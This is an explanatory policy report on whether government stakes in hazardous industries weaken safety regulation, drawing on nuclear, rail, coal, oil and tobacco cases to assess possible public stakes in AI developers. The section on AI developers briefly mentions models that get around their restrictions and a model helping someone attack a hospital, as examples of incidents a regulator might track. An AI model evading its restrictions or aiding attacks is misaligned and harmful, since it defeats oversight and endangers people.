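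Promotion and ownership can also create different incentives. A promoter may punish a careless company to protect the reputation of the rest, and METI needed a regulator that people trusted if it wanted any reactors to restart. A shareholder in the careless company loses money from the punishment. However, a promoter has a stronger motive than a shareholder does to hide bad news that affects every company, as the AEC did with its cooling tests.

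The White House promotes American AI now, so p is probably above zero whether or not the government buys shares.

### The United States turns back toward promotion

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress required the NRC to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The NRC adopted a new mission statement in January 2025 that includes "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

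President Trump went further that May with Executive Order 14300, under which the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" (White House, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The agency must also weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power when it licenses reactors. The order gives it at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running, and it calls for staff cuts (*Executive Order 14300*, 2025). The NRC had until November 2026 to rewrite its rules.

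Two other instructions concern the old disputes. The NRC must reconsider the assumption that even small doses of radiation carry some risk. It must also reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose warning the AEC overrode in 1956, to the minimum the law requires.

There is a case for weighing a reactor's benefits, since replacing a coal plant can save lives and the neutral regulator in the model counts the losses from delay. But the Atomic Energy Act requires adequate protection of the public, and a federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection means. An executive order cannot repeal that standard, but it can change how willing officials are to find that a design meets it, especially under a deadline.

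The president has also weakened the NRC's independence. In June 2025 he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no reason. *Trump orders dramatic speedup of US nuclear development* (Behr, 2025) reports that orders signed on the same day as the NRC reform gave the Energy and Defense departments larger roles in developing reactors. The Energy Department may authorise some test reactors itself, so one department again both promotes a kind of reactor and judges its safety.

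In October 2025 the government, which was already promoting nuclear power, also took a financial interest in it. It signed a binding term sheet with the reactor maker Westinghouse and its owners, the investment firm Brookfield and the uranium producer Cameco. The government promised to arrange financing and help obtain permits for at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors in the United States. In return it would receive 20% of any cash that Westinghouse pays its owners beyond the first $17.5 billion.

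The government does not own Westinghouse shares under these terms. Its right to the money takes effect only when it makes a final investment decision and signs definitive agreements to build the $80 billion of reactors. It could require Westinghouse to list on a stock exchange if, by January 2029, the company's expected value in a listing reached $30 billion. The government's interest would then turn into a warrant for shares worth 20% of the company's value above $17.5 billion, or $2.5 billion at a $30 billion valuation.

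This arrangement creates a larger conflict than the sum suggests, because the government earns nothing unless reactors go ahead and has promised to help with the permits. Much of the technical risk is familiar, because the NRC has already certified Westinghouse's AP1000 design and two such reactors run in Georgia. But the NRC still has to judge each new site and inspect construction, and it also reviews competing designs in which the government may have no share. If the NRC took longer to review those designs, utilities would have another reason to order from Westinghouse.

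## Are state-owned firms safer or more dangerous in hazardous industries?

If regulators are lenient toward state-owned firms, those firms should eventually have more accidents. Few studies compare state and private firms closely enough to test this, and those that do show no consistent difference. In Chinese data, workplace deaths are more clearly linked to having a former senior official among a firm's executives than to having the state among its shareholders.

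### Two opposite predictions

Safety measures cost money now, and the accidents they are meant to prevent might never happen. A private owner keeps whatever a company saves by putting off repairs, so opponents of privatisation expect private firms to spend too little on safety. A public owner has less use for those savings and may have more to lose from a disaster. If the damage exceeds what a private company is worth, the company can go bankrupt and its shareholders lose only their shares. The government often pays the rest, as Japan's did after Fukushima.

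Critics of public ownership expect state-owned firms to be more dangerous, because managers who count on government bailouts and few fines have less reason to make repairs, and politicians who want cheap electricity or train fares may refuse to fund the repairs. These pressures can all act on one firm at once, so only accident records can show which are stronger.

### Why raw accident counts mislead

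Accident counts mean little without a measure of how many people or machines were exposed to the danger. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) reports that level-crossing accidents from 2000 to 2009 killed almost the same number of people per thousand crossings each year in the United States and Britain, at 1.47 and 1.42. Per billion kilometres that trains travelled, however, they killed about 291 people in the United States and 20 in Britain, because the United States has far more crossings for the distance its trains travel.

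Changes in reporting can also look like changes in safety. When British railway authorities adopted a new way of classifying unexplained deaths on the track, the share they counted as trespassing accidents instead of suicides fell from 49% to about 18%, while the total hardly changed. After China's government tightened its disclosure rules in 2008, the share of listed firms in hazardous industries that reported a death rose eightfold in a year.

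A plant's age also affects its safety record. A government that sells its newest plants and keeps the oldest will seem careless even if it maintains the old ones well. The most useful studies therefore follow the same railway, plant or firm through a change of ownership and estimate what would have happened without the change.

### Railways before and after privatisation

Britain split its state railway, British Rail, into about 100 organisations and privatised it from April 1994, as Evans's *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007) describes. Accident rates had already been falling for decades, which would bias a simple before-and-after comparison in the private companies' favour. Evans therefore compared the private railway's record with a projection of the earlier trend. He did the same for Japan, which privatised its national railway in 1987.

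| Type of accident | Yearly trend before privatisation | Expected number after | Actual number | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, fatal collisions, derailments and overruns, 1994–2003 | −5.0% | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) |
| Britain, other fatal accidents, such as trains hitting people, 1994–2003 | −3.6% | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) |
| Japan, fatal and non-fatal train accidents, 1987–2006 | −5.0% | 452 | 331 | −121 (70) |

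Evans considers these results strong evidence that privatisation did not make railways more dangerous, though he does not claim that it made them safer. The evidence is strong for accidents to individuals in Britain, where the difference is more than four times its standard error. Fatal collisions and derailments are too rare to support the same confidence. The British figures are compatible with anything from about 12 fewer of these accidents than expected to eight more, and eight more would have been a serious deterioration.

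One crash can also outweigh years of improvement. There were slightly fewer train accidents after privatisation, but more people than expected died in them because the 1999 collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31. Evans sees no reason to blame privatisation for the severity of that crash. He notes that worries about privatisation and deregulation prompted stricter safety rules and extra inspectors, which may explain some of the good results.

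Few studies compare the safety of state-owned and private firms. Evans cites a 2007 review by Egan and colleagues, who looked for studies of how privatisation had affected health and safety in any industry in richer countries since 1945. They found 13,359 titles, of which only 11 had usable findings, and no robust evidence that privatisation increased injuries to employees or customers.

### American reactors under new owners

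From the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent power producers. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in several safety measures at reactors after their sale with changes at other reactors over the same years, and found that safety improved after the sales. In her own summary, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, she claims only that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

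Hausman's study tests whether a stronger profit motive makes reactor operators careless. It does not compare state with private ownership, because the sellers were mainly private companies whose prices the states regulated. Under that regulation, a utility earned a return on its investment that depended little on how efficiently it ran the reactor. After a sale, an idle reactor earned nothing, so its managers had a financial reason to avoid any incident that might shut it down.

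This encouraging result has limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected the reactors under both kinds of owner, so the study does not show how profit-seeking operators behave without a strong regulator. No US reactor melted down in those years, so the study could measure only lesser problems. Hausman also pointed out that some ageing plants might struggle to stay profitable. An owner who expects to close a reactor soon has less future income to protect by running it safely.

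### Coal mines and political connections in China

China's coal industry is weak evidence that state ownership improves safety, because the state owned most of the large, well-equipped mines. In the early 2000s, official figures showed several times as many deaths per tonne of coal at township and village mines, many of them privately run, as at the large state mines. The true gap was even wider if small mines could hide deaths more easily, as they probably could. But the difference mostly reflects size and equipment. The large mines had more machinery, better ventilation and trained engineers, while many small ones relied on hand tools and some had no licence.

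A low death rate per tonne did not rule out disasters. In February 2005 a gas explosion killed 214 people at Sunjiawan, a state-owned mine. An accident at a large mine can kill more people because more are underground.

The Ministry of Coal Industry, which once regulated these mines, had the same conflict of interest as the US Atomic Energy Commission. It was responsible for both raising output and keeping miners safe. A separate State Administration of Work Safety took over enforcement in 2001, but much of it was left to local safety boards, which answered to local officials who won promotion by attracting investment and increasing growth.

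Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied whether politically connected firms were more dangerous. Their data covered 276 listed Chinese firms in mining, chemicals, metals, oil and construction from 2008 to 2013, during which 1,332 workers died. They counted a firm as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or had held a government post of at least that rank.

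Connected firms had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other firms. After Fisman and Wang adjusted for differences such as sales, industry and province, the death rate at connected firms was still about three times as high. Among firms that gained or lost a connected executive during the study, a firm's death rate was more than twice as high when it had one.

Death rates per employee may be too high for construction firms, which mostly use contract workers. The data include these workers' deaths, but the employment figures may omit the workers themselves. A firm that expected trouble might also hire a former mayor to deal with it. Fisman and Wang doubt this explanation because connected firms' share prices fell further than others' after fatal accidents, which suggests that investors did not expect the connection to protect the firm.

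Political connections seem to shield firms from scrutiny before an accident. Among firms whose connections changed, Fisman and Wang found no press reports of major safety violations at connected firms in years without worker deaths. The rate for unconnected firms in such years was 4.6%, though a gap that large could arise by chance about 11% of the time. In years when workers died, the rate was about 16% for both groups.

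The effect of state ownership was much less clear. Firms with a larger state share had more deaths in total, even after adjustment for sales, but not significantly more deaths per employee. The per-employee estimate is imprecise, and a wholly state-owned firm might have anything from about 40% fewer deaths per employee than a firm without state shareholders to more than twice as many. Fisman and Wang also adjusted for political connections, which were more common at firms with large state shares. If state ownership leads firms to hire former officials, this adjustment hides part of the harm that ownership does.

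One reform may have weakened the protection. From 2005, some provinces refused to promote officials whose areas exceeded a limit on deaths at work. In provinces that adopted such a policy during the study period, the death rate afterwards was 86% lower at connected firms and 30% lower at the others. Deaths were falling across the country, and coal-dependent provinces were more likely to adopt the policy, but a national trend does not easily explain the larger fall at connected firms. Connected firms also received fewer pollution fines after the change, so some may have used their influence to evade environmental rules instead.

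### The Kingston ash spill

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which the US government owns, shows that a firm can neglect a danger even when it has no shareholders to please. At its Kingston power plant, workers mixed coal ash with water and stored it behind earth dikes, building new dikes on top of old ash as the site filled. On 22 December 2008 the dikes gave way. About 5.4 million cubic yards of ash spread over 300 acres and destroyed or damaged 26 homes, though nobody died. TVA put the cost at $675 million to $975 million, excluding lawsuits, fines and some other expenses.

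TVA had received warnings for more than 20 years, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Kingston Fossil Plant Ash Spill Root Cause Study* (2009). In 1985 a TVA engineer reported that one dike did not match its design and was weaker than it should have been. In 2004 a consultant warned that a layer of loose ash might turn liquid, for example in an earthquake, and recommended better drainage, which TVA never installed. Later that year a second consultant told TVA to estimate the risk properly and strengthen the ground if necessary. TVA did not follow that advice either, and its chief executive said he could not find out why.

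TVA had relevant expertise, since it ran a safety programme for its 49 dams. After a 1987 memo about the rising dikes, staff discussed putting the ash ponds under that programme, which would have required much stricter engineering and inspections. Some managers objected that this was unnecessary and that no rule required it, and the ponds stayed outside the programme. The inspector general's engineering consultant concluded that including them would have made TVA much more likely to notice what was wrong.

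Outside inspection did not prevent the failure. Tennessee's environmental agency had licensed the site as a landfill, and its inspectors visited every three months and found no deficiencies in August 2008. The agency had also approved a plan to pile the ash higher. TVA submitted the first consultant's study with its application, but the agency could find no record of receiving the second, more critical study.

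After the spill, TVA let its lawyers define the investigation into the cause. They barred the engineering firm they hired from judging TVA's design standards or looking at its other ash ponds. The firm's report emphasised an unusual layer of slime beneath the ash, which made the accident look almost impossible to foresee. A consultant to TVA's inspector general thought the pile's height and shape and the wetness of the ash mattered at least as much. The inspector general found no sign that anyone had influenced the engineers' conclusions, but accused TVA of putting its legal defence ahead of openness.

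A separate inquiry for TVA's board found poor checks and balances and too little priority for prevention, according to a later report by the TVA Office of the Inspector General. Kingston shows that removing the profit motive does not remove the wish to avoid expense, blame and lawsuits. It does not prove that public owners are worse, since private power companies have had similar failures. Investor-owned Duke Energy, for example, spilled coal ash into the Dan River in North Carolina in 2014. Kingston also shows one advantage of public ownership, since few private companies have an inspector general who publishes a report this critical of his own employer.

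### Money and inspection matter under any owner

The main American railways stayed private while their safety worsened and then improved, so they help to separate the effects of ownership from those of the conditions that often change with it. In the 1960s they were in financial trouble and spent too little on their track, and derailments increased. After Congress freed them to set their own prices in 1980, they earned and invested more, and deaths fell. Evans reports that Ian Savage attributes the improvement partly to this money and partly to a federal safety regulator with stronger powers, which made sure the railways spent it on track and trains.

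The evidence on whether state-owned firms are safer is mixed, partly because those firms differ in their resources and oversight. China's large state mines had money and engineers that village mines lacked. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal utility, had both, but neither its managers nor the state of Tennessee applied the right standard to its coal ash ponds. When a government buys or sells a company, the effect on safety probably depends on whether the company's budget, expertise, inspectors or political connections also change.

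### AI developers without an accident record

The worst accidents that people fear from AI have never happened, so nobody can compare how often they occur under public and private owners. Even if five developers each operated for ten years without a catastrophe, that record would show with 95% confidence only that each developer's risk was below about 6% a year, assuming the risk was constant and the same for all five. A public stake that raised the annual risk from 1% to 2% could easily go undetected.

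Regulators could compare lesser incidents, such as security breaches or models that get around their restrictions. Developers would have to report them under the same definitions; otherwise a company that reported more honestly would look more dangerous. Even good data on small incidents might not predict large ones, as Ladbroke Grove showed. Routine checks can also mislead. The day before the Kingston dikes failed, TVA staff inspected them by eye and noted no problems.

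Hausman's reason for optimism about profit-seeking owners may not apply to AI either. A serious incident at a reactor stops its owner from selling electricity, but a developer whose model helps someone attack a hospital may keep selling access to the model. The profit motive gives a developer reason to prevent an accident only if the accident would reduce its sales, lead to a lawsuit or damage its reputation. A public owner might care more about harm to outsiders, but public ownership did not stop TVA from harming its neighbours.

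The Chinese evidence suggests watching whom a government stake brings into a company, as well as the size of the stake. A passive 5% holding brings in nobody. The board seats in Senator Sanders's bill would, although a director appointed to restrain a developer is very different from a former mayor hired to win favours. Tying regulators' promotions to safety would be harder for AI than in China, where provinces could count deaths every year. Chinese firms with political connections also seem to have lost their protection only after workers had died, which would be too late if the first serious AI accident were also the worst.

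## Does splitting owner, policymaker and regulator work in the oil industry?

Norway owns 67% of Equinor, which operates about 70% of the country's oil and gas production, and it also licenses, taxes and inspects the company. To limit the conflict of interest, it gives these jobs to different public bodies. Development agencies often recommend this "Norwegian model" to other oil producers. The split seems to help where a state already has competent officials and rival political parties that will expose abuses. It is much less clear whether the split makes oil production safer, because the main studies measure output, revenue and accountability, not accidents.

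### Who answers to whom in Norway

The table shows the main bodies as of November 2025, based on Norskpetroleum.no's *State organisation of petroleum activities*, an official guide.

| Body | Job | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Equinor | Produces oil and gas as a listed company | Its shareholders; the trade ministry manages the state's 67% |
| Petoro | Manages the state's own shares in individual fields and pipelines | Trade ministry, as sole owner |
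| Norwegian Offshore Directorate | Regulates exploration and production, and advises on policy | Energy ministry |
| Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil) | Regulates safety and working conditions | Energy ministry |
| Norwegian Environment Agency | Enforces pollution law | Climate and environment ministry |

Equinor's shareholders and employees elect an assembly that chooses the board, and the board hires the chief executive, so formally a minister can influence the company only through the state's votes. Petoro's board answers to the minister directly. The government appoints the heads of the two oil agencies, and parliament funds them through the state budget. A company that dislikes an agency's decision can appeal to the ministry above it, so the energy minister can overrule both the directorate and the safety authority. Parliament debates the largest projects.

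Norway separates these roles only partly. Until the early 2020s, the ministry that made oil policy also managed the state's Equinor shares. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate is not neutral about whether companies produce oil, since its main objective, according to its *About us* page, is to get the greatest possible value for society from oil and gas, with due regard for safety and the environment. The state also sells the output of its two holdings as one portfolio. Petoro's *Mandate and Core Responsibilities* describes a "joint ownership strategy", under which the trade ministry instructs Equinor on marketing the state's oil and gas.

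Norway's safety authority, Havtil, reported to the labour ministry in 2019 but now reports to the energy ministry, which promotes the petroleum industry and is responsible for the sector as a whole. A minister who wants a field to open on time is therefore also the safety director's superior. Japan's nuclear safety agency was in a similar position before Fukushima, although Norway's conflict of interest is milder because Havtil is a specialist agency with its own director.

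### Norway wanted to restrain its oil company

Norway's parliament created both the directorate and the state oil company, called Statoil until 2018, in 1972. Statoil soon became powerful enough to worry politicians. Its first chief executive, the experienced Labour politician Arve Johnsen, used his influence to win advantages in licensing, according to Thurber and Istad's *Norway's Evolving Champion*. Forecasts in the early 1980s suggested that Statoil might control a third of the government's revenue by about 2000.

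Krogh's *Curbing the cash flow* describes how the Conservatives set out to "clip Statoil's wings" after they took office in 1981. Civil servants in the oil ministry helped, because they resented Statoil for getting politicians to approve its plans without considering the ministry's assessments. A commission under a Supreme Court judge, Jens Christian Mellbye, proposed sending much of Statoil's income straight to the Treasury and ending its veto over decisions in fields it shared with other companies. At two large fields, Gullfaks and Troll, the government proposed to take over 73 percentage points of Statoil's 85% interest.

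Labour called the commission's work made to order but offered to negotiate, and parliament unanimously approved a compromise in June 1984. In exchange for Labour's support, the reform left Statoil's most profitable field, Statfjord, untouched. Statoil kept collecting Statfjord's income while the state paid most of the bills at more expensive fields, so when the oil price collapsed in 1986, the reform meant to restrain Statoil enriched it for a time.

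The state separated these roles further in 2001, when it listed Statoil on the stock exchange and created Petoro to manage its direct holdings. It also sold 15% of those holdings to Statoil to prepare the company for the listing, according to KeyFacts Energy.

These reforms took money and votes away from Statoil but did not reduce the Norwegian state's financial interest in oil. If anything, they made that interest more direct, because the Treasury now received income from the fields and paid their costs without a company in between. Norway had mainly been trying to keep a state company from dominating the government, which is a different problem from keeping a government's financial interest from influencing its safety inspectors.

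### Brazil split the roles and then blurred them

Brazil began with almost no separation between the three roles. It gave a monopoly to Petrobras, the state oil company founded in 1954, and over the next two decades the company increasingly set policy and regulated itself. Heller and Marcel (2012), in *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots*, credit this freedom for much of the company's technical success. General Ernesto Geisel, who became Petrobras's president in 1968, insisted that the energy ministry leave the company largely alone so that it could build expertise, and it became a world leader in deepwater drilling.

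After democracy returned to Brazil in the 1980s, pressure grew for competition and openness. A 1997 law opened the oil industry to other companies and created a regulator, the National Petroleum Agency (ANP). By then the country had much stronger institutions than in 1954, and Petrobras had engineers who could compete without a monopoly.

Creating a separate regulator, the ANP, did not immediately bring strict safety regulation to Brazil. In March 2001, explosions on P-36, a Petrobras platform off Rio de Janeiro, killed 11 workers, and the platform sank five days later. The ANP and the navy investigated and found failures in how Petrobras had operated and maintained the platform. The ANP had been auctioning exploration areas since 1999 but did not adopt a full set of rules for managing offshore safety until 2007.

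Brazil partly reversed the reform after Petrobras found enormous oil deposits beneath a layer of salt under the seabed. Laws passed in 2010 required Petrobras to operate every new production-sharing contract in that area and hold at least a 30% stake in each. Congress ended the requirement in 2016 but gave Petrobras first choice of which fields to operate.

Ministers used the government's control of Petrobras's board in ways that an oil regulator could not prevent. Dilma Rousseff chaired the board from 2003 to 2010, at first while she was also energy minister. Guido Mantega, the finance minister, then chaired it while the company sold imported petrol and diesel at a loss, which helped the government hold down inflation. Brazilian law let companies set their own fuel prices, so the government could control Petrobras's prices through the board, without regulation.

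Starting in 2014, police and prosecutors uncovered a scheme in which construction companies rigged bids for Petrobras contracts and bribed its executives, some of whom owed their jobs to political parties. Politicians and parties took a share. Petrobras wrote off 6.2 billion reais, about $2 billion, for the overpayments. Brazil's Supreme Court later annulled several convictions on procedural grounds, but nobody seriously disputes that the bribery happened. The job of the ANP, Brazil's oil regulator, was to oversee oil production, so even an excellent regulator would probably have missed the scheme.

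A licensing dispute with the environmental agency, Ibama, has tested the separation more directly. In May 2023 Ibama refused to let Petrobras drill an exploratory well off the state of Amapá, in a basin near the mouth of the Amazon. Petrobras appealed. In February 2025 President Lula, whose government controls the company, complained that Ibama was a government agency that seemed to be working against the government. Ibama's technical staff again recommended refusal, but the agency's head let the process continue, and Ibama granted the licence in October 2025. Petrobras suspended drilling in January 2026 after drilling fluid leaked.

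Ibama withheld approval for more than two years, which a regulator inside the oil ministry might not have done. During that time Petrobras improved its emergency plans, adding a wildlife rescue centre and carrying out a full-scale drill, so political pressure does not necessarily explain the final decision. But in 2018 Ibama had refused to let the French company Total drill in the same basin, and Total gave up. Two cases, one private and one state, are too few to establish favouritism, particularly as the companies' plans differed. They do show that a state company can have the country's president argue its case in public, an advantage Total lacked.

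### When the split helps

*Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* (Thurber, Hults and Heller, 2011), the best-known test of that model, studied ten countries that ran their oil industries in widely different ways. It concluded that a country can develop its oil successfully without separating the roles of owner, policymaker and regulator. The countries where separation had worked had both capable institutions and strong political competition.

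They found that leaders without serious rivals could often manage adequately with one body as both company and regulator, although the arrangement might not survive a change in politics. A country with few skilled officials might do better to keep the roles together until it had trained more. The hardest cases were countries with lively political competition and weak institutions, where nobody can control the whole industry and officials struggle to make a separation work. An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, gives Nigeria as the example.

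Heller and Marcel explain some of this in their follow-up on countries with little administrative or technical capacity. If only a few dozen people in a country understand oil contracts, dividing them among a ministry, a regulator and a company may leave all three too weak to do their jobs. A state oil company can usually pay more than the civil service, so the best people end up there. Angola therefore let its state company, Sonangol, regulate foreign oil companies through decades of war, and Sonangol negotiated hard and secured a large share of the revenue for the state. Malaysia's Petronas became technically excellent while acting as company, regulator and policymaker.

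Angola also shows the drawbacks of combining these roles. Sonangol answered to the president and his circle, while corruption was widespread and much of the population lacked basic services. A new president removed his predecessor's daughter as head of Sonangol and in 2019 moved its licensing powers to a separate agency, so the old arrangement depended on who was in charge.

Nigeria tried an independent regulator three times between 1971 and 2011. Each time, the presidency and the state oil company kept the real power, and the regulators' limited influence mostly gave officials another way to collect bribes. A 2021 law has since created new regulators and turned the state company into a commercial one. Mozambique did better with a similar design, but Norway had been training Mozambican officials since 1983, and Mozambique's state oil company remained too poor to pay for its shares in projects.

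Heller and Marcel scored 15 cases from 1 to 5 on accountability and on technical and economic performance. Their scores, averaged by type of system, are below.

| Who regulated | Cases | Average accountability | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| State oil company | 6 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Separate regulator | 5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Systems with a separate regulator scored higher on accountability, and systems run by the state company scored higher on performance. Neither difference is strong evidence. The scores are Heller and Marcel's own judgements of a few countries that differed in geology, wealth and experience of war. They left Nigeria out of the scoring table because it kept changing systems. Counting it as a separated system, with the scores they give it elsewhere, would lower that group's averages to 3.0 and 2.8. One of their four tests of accountability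 is whether public bodies have clearly divided roles, which favours separated systems however they behave.

Other evidence is more favourable to the split. Doric and Dimovski (2018), in *Managing petroleum sector performance*, cite an estimate by Kemal (2016) that a country raises its national income by around 10% when it creates a separate regulator and makes its state oil company purely commercial. Kemal also suggests that the effect may depend on political conditions. Ten per cent is a very large gain from reorganising one industry, and some of it may come from other improvements that governments make at the same time. Doric and Dimovski recommend separation after comparing ten European countries, but they chose countries with fairly stable politics and similar institutions, where Thurber and colleagues would expect it to work.

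For a regulator of dangerous technology, the more serious problem is how these studies define success. Heller and Marcel judge it by efficient production, a fair share of revenue for the state and effective monitoring. A state company that regulates itself could do well by those standards and still neglect safety.

### How strict is Norway's safety regulator?

In January 2019 the Office of the Auditor General of Norway published a review of the safety authority, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA). *Investigation of the PSA's follow-up of health, safety and environment* mainly covered 2013 to 2017. In the cases the auditors examined, the PSA's inspections had little effect on what companies did. The PSA usually responded well to accidents and reports of concern, but it was too slow to take firm action and did not always check that companies had fixed the problems it found.

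The most embarrassing case was Goliat, an oil platform in the Barents Sea. The authority let the Italian company Eni start production before anyone had properly ensured that the platform was safe. The Barents Observer (2019) counted 57 reported safety cases after Eni installed it in 2015, and quoted the auditors as saying that the breaches "challenge the current trust-based model", in which companies are mainly responsible for finding and correcting their own hazards.

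The audit does not suggest that the authority was protecting the state's company, Statoil. The full report, *The Office of the Auditor General's investigation of the PSA's follow-up*, devotes chapters to four cases. Eni ran Goliat and Shell ran the Nyhamna gas plant, while Statoil ran the Mongstad refinery and had hired the drilling rig Songa Endurance. Statoil owned 35% of Goliat, so delay would have cost the state money, but a habit of trusting companies is a simpler explanation than ownership for leniency toward all of them.

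The auditor's independence mattered here. Auditor general Per-Kristian Foss, a former Conservative finance minister, disputed the Petroleum Safety Authority's claim that his report was broadly supportive, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Auditor slams oil safety regulator* (2019). The authority's director refused to resign but accepted the call for stricter supervision. The authority's next annual report, *Annual Report PSA 2019*, described the criticism as a yardstick for that year's work.

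Competition, one of the original checks on Statoil, has weakened. The Mellbye commission wanted to strengthen Norway's two other oil companies, Norsk Hydro and Saga, as rivals to Statoil. Hydro took over Saga in 1999, and Statoil merged with Hydro's oil business in 2007. World Oil (2016) put the combined company's share of Norwegian petroleum activity at close to 80% and suggested this might be excessive. When one company runs most of an industry, inspectors have fewer competitors to compare it with, and stopping its work costs the country more.

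Climate policy raises a different doubt about whether the state as a whole can regulate an industry that brings it so much money. The energy ministry expected oil and gas to bring the state 680 billion kroner in 2024, about $64 billion, according to Offshore's *Norwegian Ministry of Energy*. That is more than 120,000 kroner for each resident. The ministry opened another licensing round in May 2025. Campaigners argue that the money explains why Norway keeps looking for oil while promising to cut emissions. The Oslo District Court gave them some support in January 2024, when it held that the ministry had approved three fields unlawfully because it had not assessed the emissions from burning their oil and gas. The state appealed.

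A government without an oil company might also have chosen to keep drilling, to protect jobs or to supply Europe with gas after Russia invaded Ukraine. Norway has also taxed carbon dioxide from its offshore platforms since 1991, which costs its own company money. But separating Equinor from its regulators could not have removed this conflict of interest, because the cabinet and parliament that decide whether to keep drilling also spend the oil money.

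### What a country needs for the split to hold

Norway had experienced officials and a mature democracy before it had oil. Thurber and Istad think this mattered more than the design of its agencies, whose development they call "a messy affair rife with conflict and uncertainty". A country copying the design would need a regulator whose staff understand the technology without relying on the company to explain it, and who earn enough that they don't all leave to work for it. It would also need people with a reason to expose a weak regulator and the power to act, as the Norwegian Conservatives had in 1981 and the auditor had in 2019.

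The regulator needs to be able to stop work without being punished for it. That is hard if it reports to the ministry responsible for developing the industry, or if the president can replace its head for refusing the state company a permit. Brazil's experience shows that the owner needs rules too. A government that can tell its company what to charge or whom to hire can do a lot of damage without interfering with the regulator.

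The United States would meet some of these conditions if it bought stakes in the AI developers, because it has rival parties, independent courts and congressional auditors. But the developers know far more about their models than most officials do. The White House also handles model releases itself, so Congress would have to create a regulator before it could separate the regulator from the owner.

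## Does income from a harmful industry weaken its regulation?

A passive stake would give a government money from an AI developer but no votes or role in management. US states have had a similar relationship with cigarette makers since 1998, when the companies agreed to pay them each year based on the number of cigarettes sold. This fiscal dependence led states to help a cigarette company they had sued a few years earlier. But it did not stop them from steeply raising cigarette taxes or banning smoking in bars, so income alone seems to weaken regulation less than critics of public stakes fear.

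### What the 1998 settlement pays for

In the 1990s, US states sued the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Forty-six of them settled with the four largest manufacturers in November 1998, and the other four made separate deals. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, the companies were to pay the 46 states an estimated $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. States had received $157.6 billion from the settlements by 2019, according to *What States Preparing for Opioid Lawsuit Funds Can Learn from Tobacco* (St. Claire, Kintopf and colleagues, 2019).

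The payments fall when cigarette sales fall. Haile (2009), in *Sin Taxes*, argues that this gives the states the same interest in sales as the companies have, and suggests it may partly explain why the states spend so little on helping people quit smoking.

The incentive is weaker for any single state than this suggests, because each state receives a fixed percentage of a national total. Sloan and Trogdon's *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies* cites an estimate that the settlement cost the companies about 62 cents a pack. South Carolina receives about 1.18% of the total, so it loses less than a cent of settlement money when a resident buys one fewer pack. California, with almost 13%, loses about 8 cents. Either state also loses all of its own cigarette tax on that pack, which averaged $1.38 across the states by 2011. The tax therefore gives a state much more financial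 reason to keep people smoking than the settlement does.

Another clause gives states a reason to police the companies' competitors. If the companies that signed lose market share to companies that did not, they can cut their payments by up to three times the loss. A state can avoid the cut by enforcing a law that makes the companies that did not sign set aside money for each cigarette they sell, but a state that doesn't enforce it can lose its whole payment for the year. Haile reports a dispute in which the states might have had to return as much as $5.3 billion. These laws have a health rationale because they keep very cheap cigarettes off the market, but they also protect the largest cigarette makers.

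### Selling the payments in advance

Many states sold their rights to future tobacco payments to get cash sooner. The buyer was a special corporation, which issued bonds to pay the state and repaid investors from the tobacco companies' payments. Johnson (2013), in *Tobacco Securitization & Public Spending*, found that 18 states and the District of Columbia had issued over $47 billion of these bonds, some of it to refinance earlier ones. California put almost $2.5 billion from a $3 billion sale in January 2003 into its general budget.

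Haile recommends such sales to remove the conflict of interest, because once a state has its cash, it is investors who lose money if people smoke less. Investors did lose money, because the deals assumed that smoking would decline only about half as fast as it did, according to ProPublica's *How Wall Street Tobacco Deals Left States With Billions in Toxic Debt*.

Selling the payments does not fully remove a state's financial interest in the tobacco industry. Some states sold only part of their payments, and New York and California promised to ask their legislatures to cover shortfalls on some of the bonds. A state that hopes to sell more bonds the next year, as several did in 2003, also needs investors to believe that the tobacco companies will survive.

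### When a judge threatened Philip Morris

In March 2003 Judge Nicholas Byron of Madison County, Illinois, ruled that Philip Morris had misled smokers about the health risks of "light" cigarettes and ordered it to pay $10.1 billion. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond, a guarantee that it could pay if it lost. Philip Morris said the bond would bankrupt it. The company was due to pay the states about $2.5 billion in settlement money on 15 April.

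Investors became wary of tobacco bonds. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that Virginia cancelled a $767 million sale and that California was counting on bond sales to reduce its budget shortfall by $4.5 billion. Christine Gregoire, Washington's attorney general and a lead negotiator of the 1998 settlement, said the attorneys general would go to Judge Byron if nobody reduced the bond. Thirty-seven states and territories then signed a brief asking him to reduce it. The National Conference of State Legislatures joined them, and its head said it had acted "solely because of the fiscal stress" on the states, according to Governing's *The Drag On Tobacco Bonds*.

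A day before the payment was due, Byron cut the bond to $6.8 billion, of which only $800 million was cash. Philip Morris paid the states on time. The Illinois Supreme Court threw out the original judgment in 2005, ruling that federal regulators had authorised the "light" label.

The states did not ask Byron to change his verdict or reduce the damages, and Gregoire maintained that the smaller bond still protected Illinois smokers. Mike Renner, who ran Ohio's anti-smoking foundation, gave Governing a public-health reason for keeping Philip Morris in business: the settlement restricted how it could market cigarettes. Still, the states owned no shares in the company and had sued it, yet they used their legal authority to help it and said openly that they were doing it for the money.

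### Did the money weaken tobacco control?

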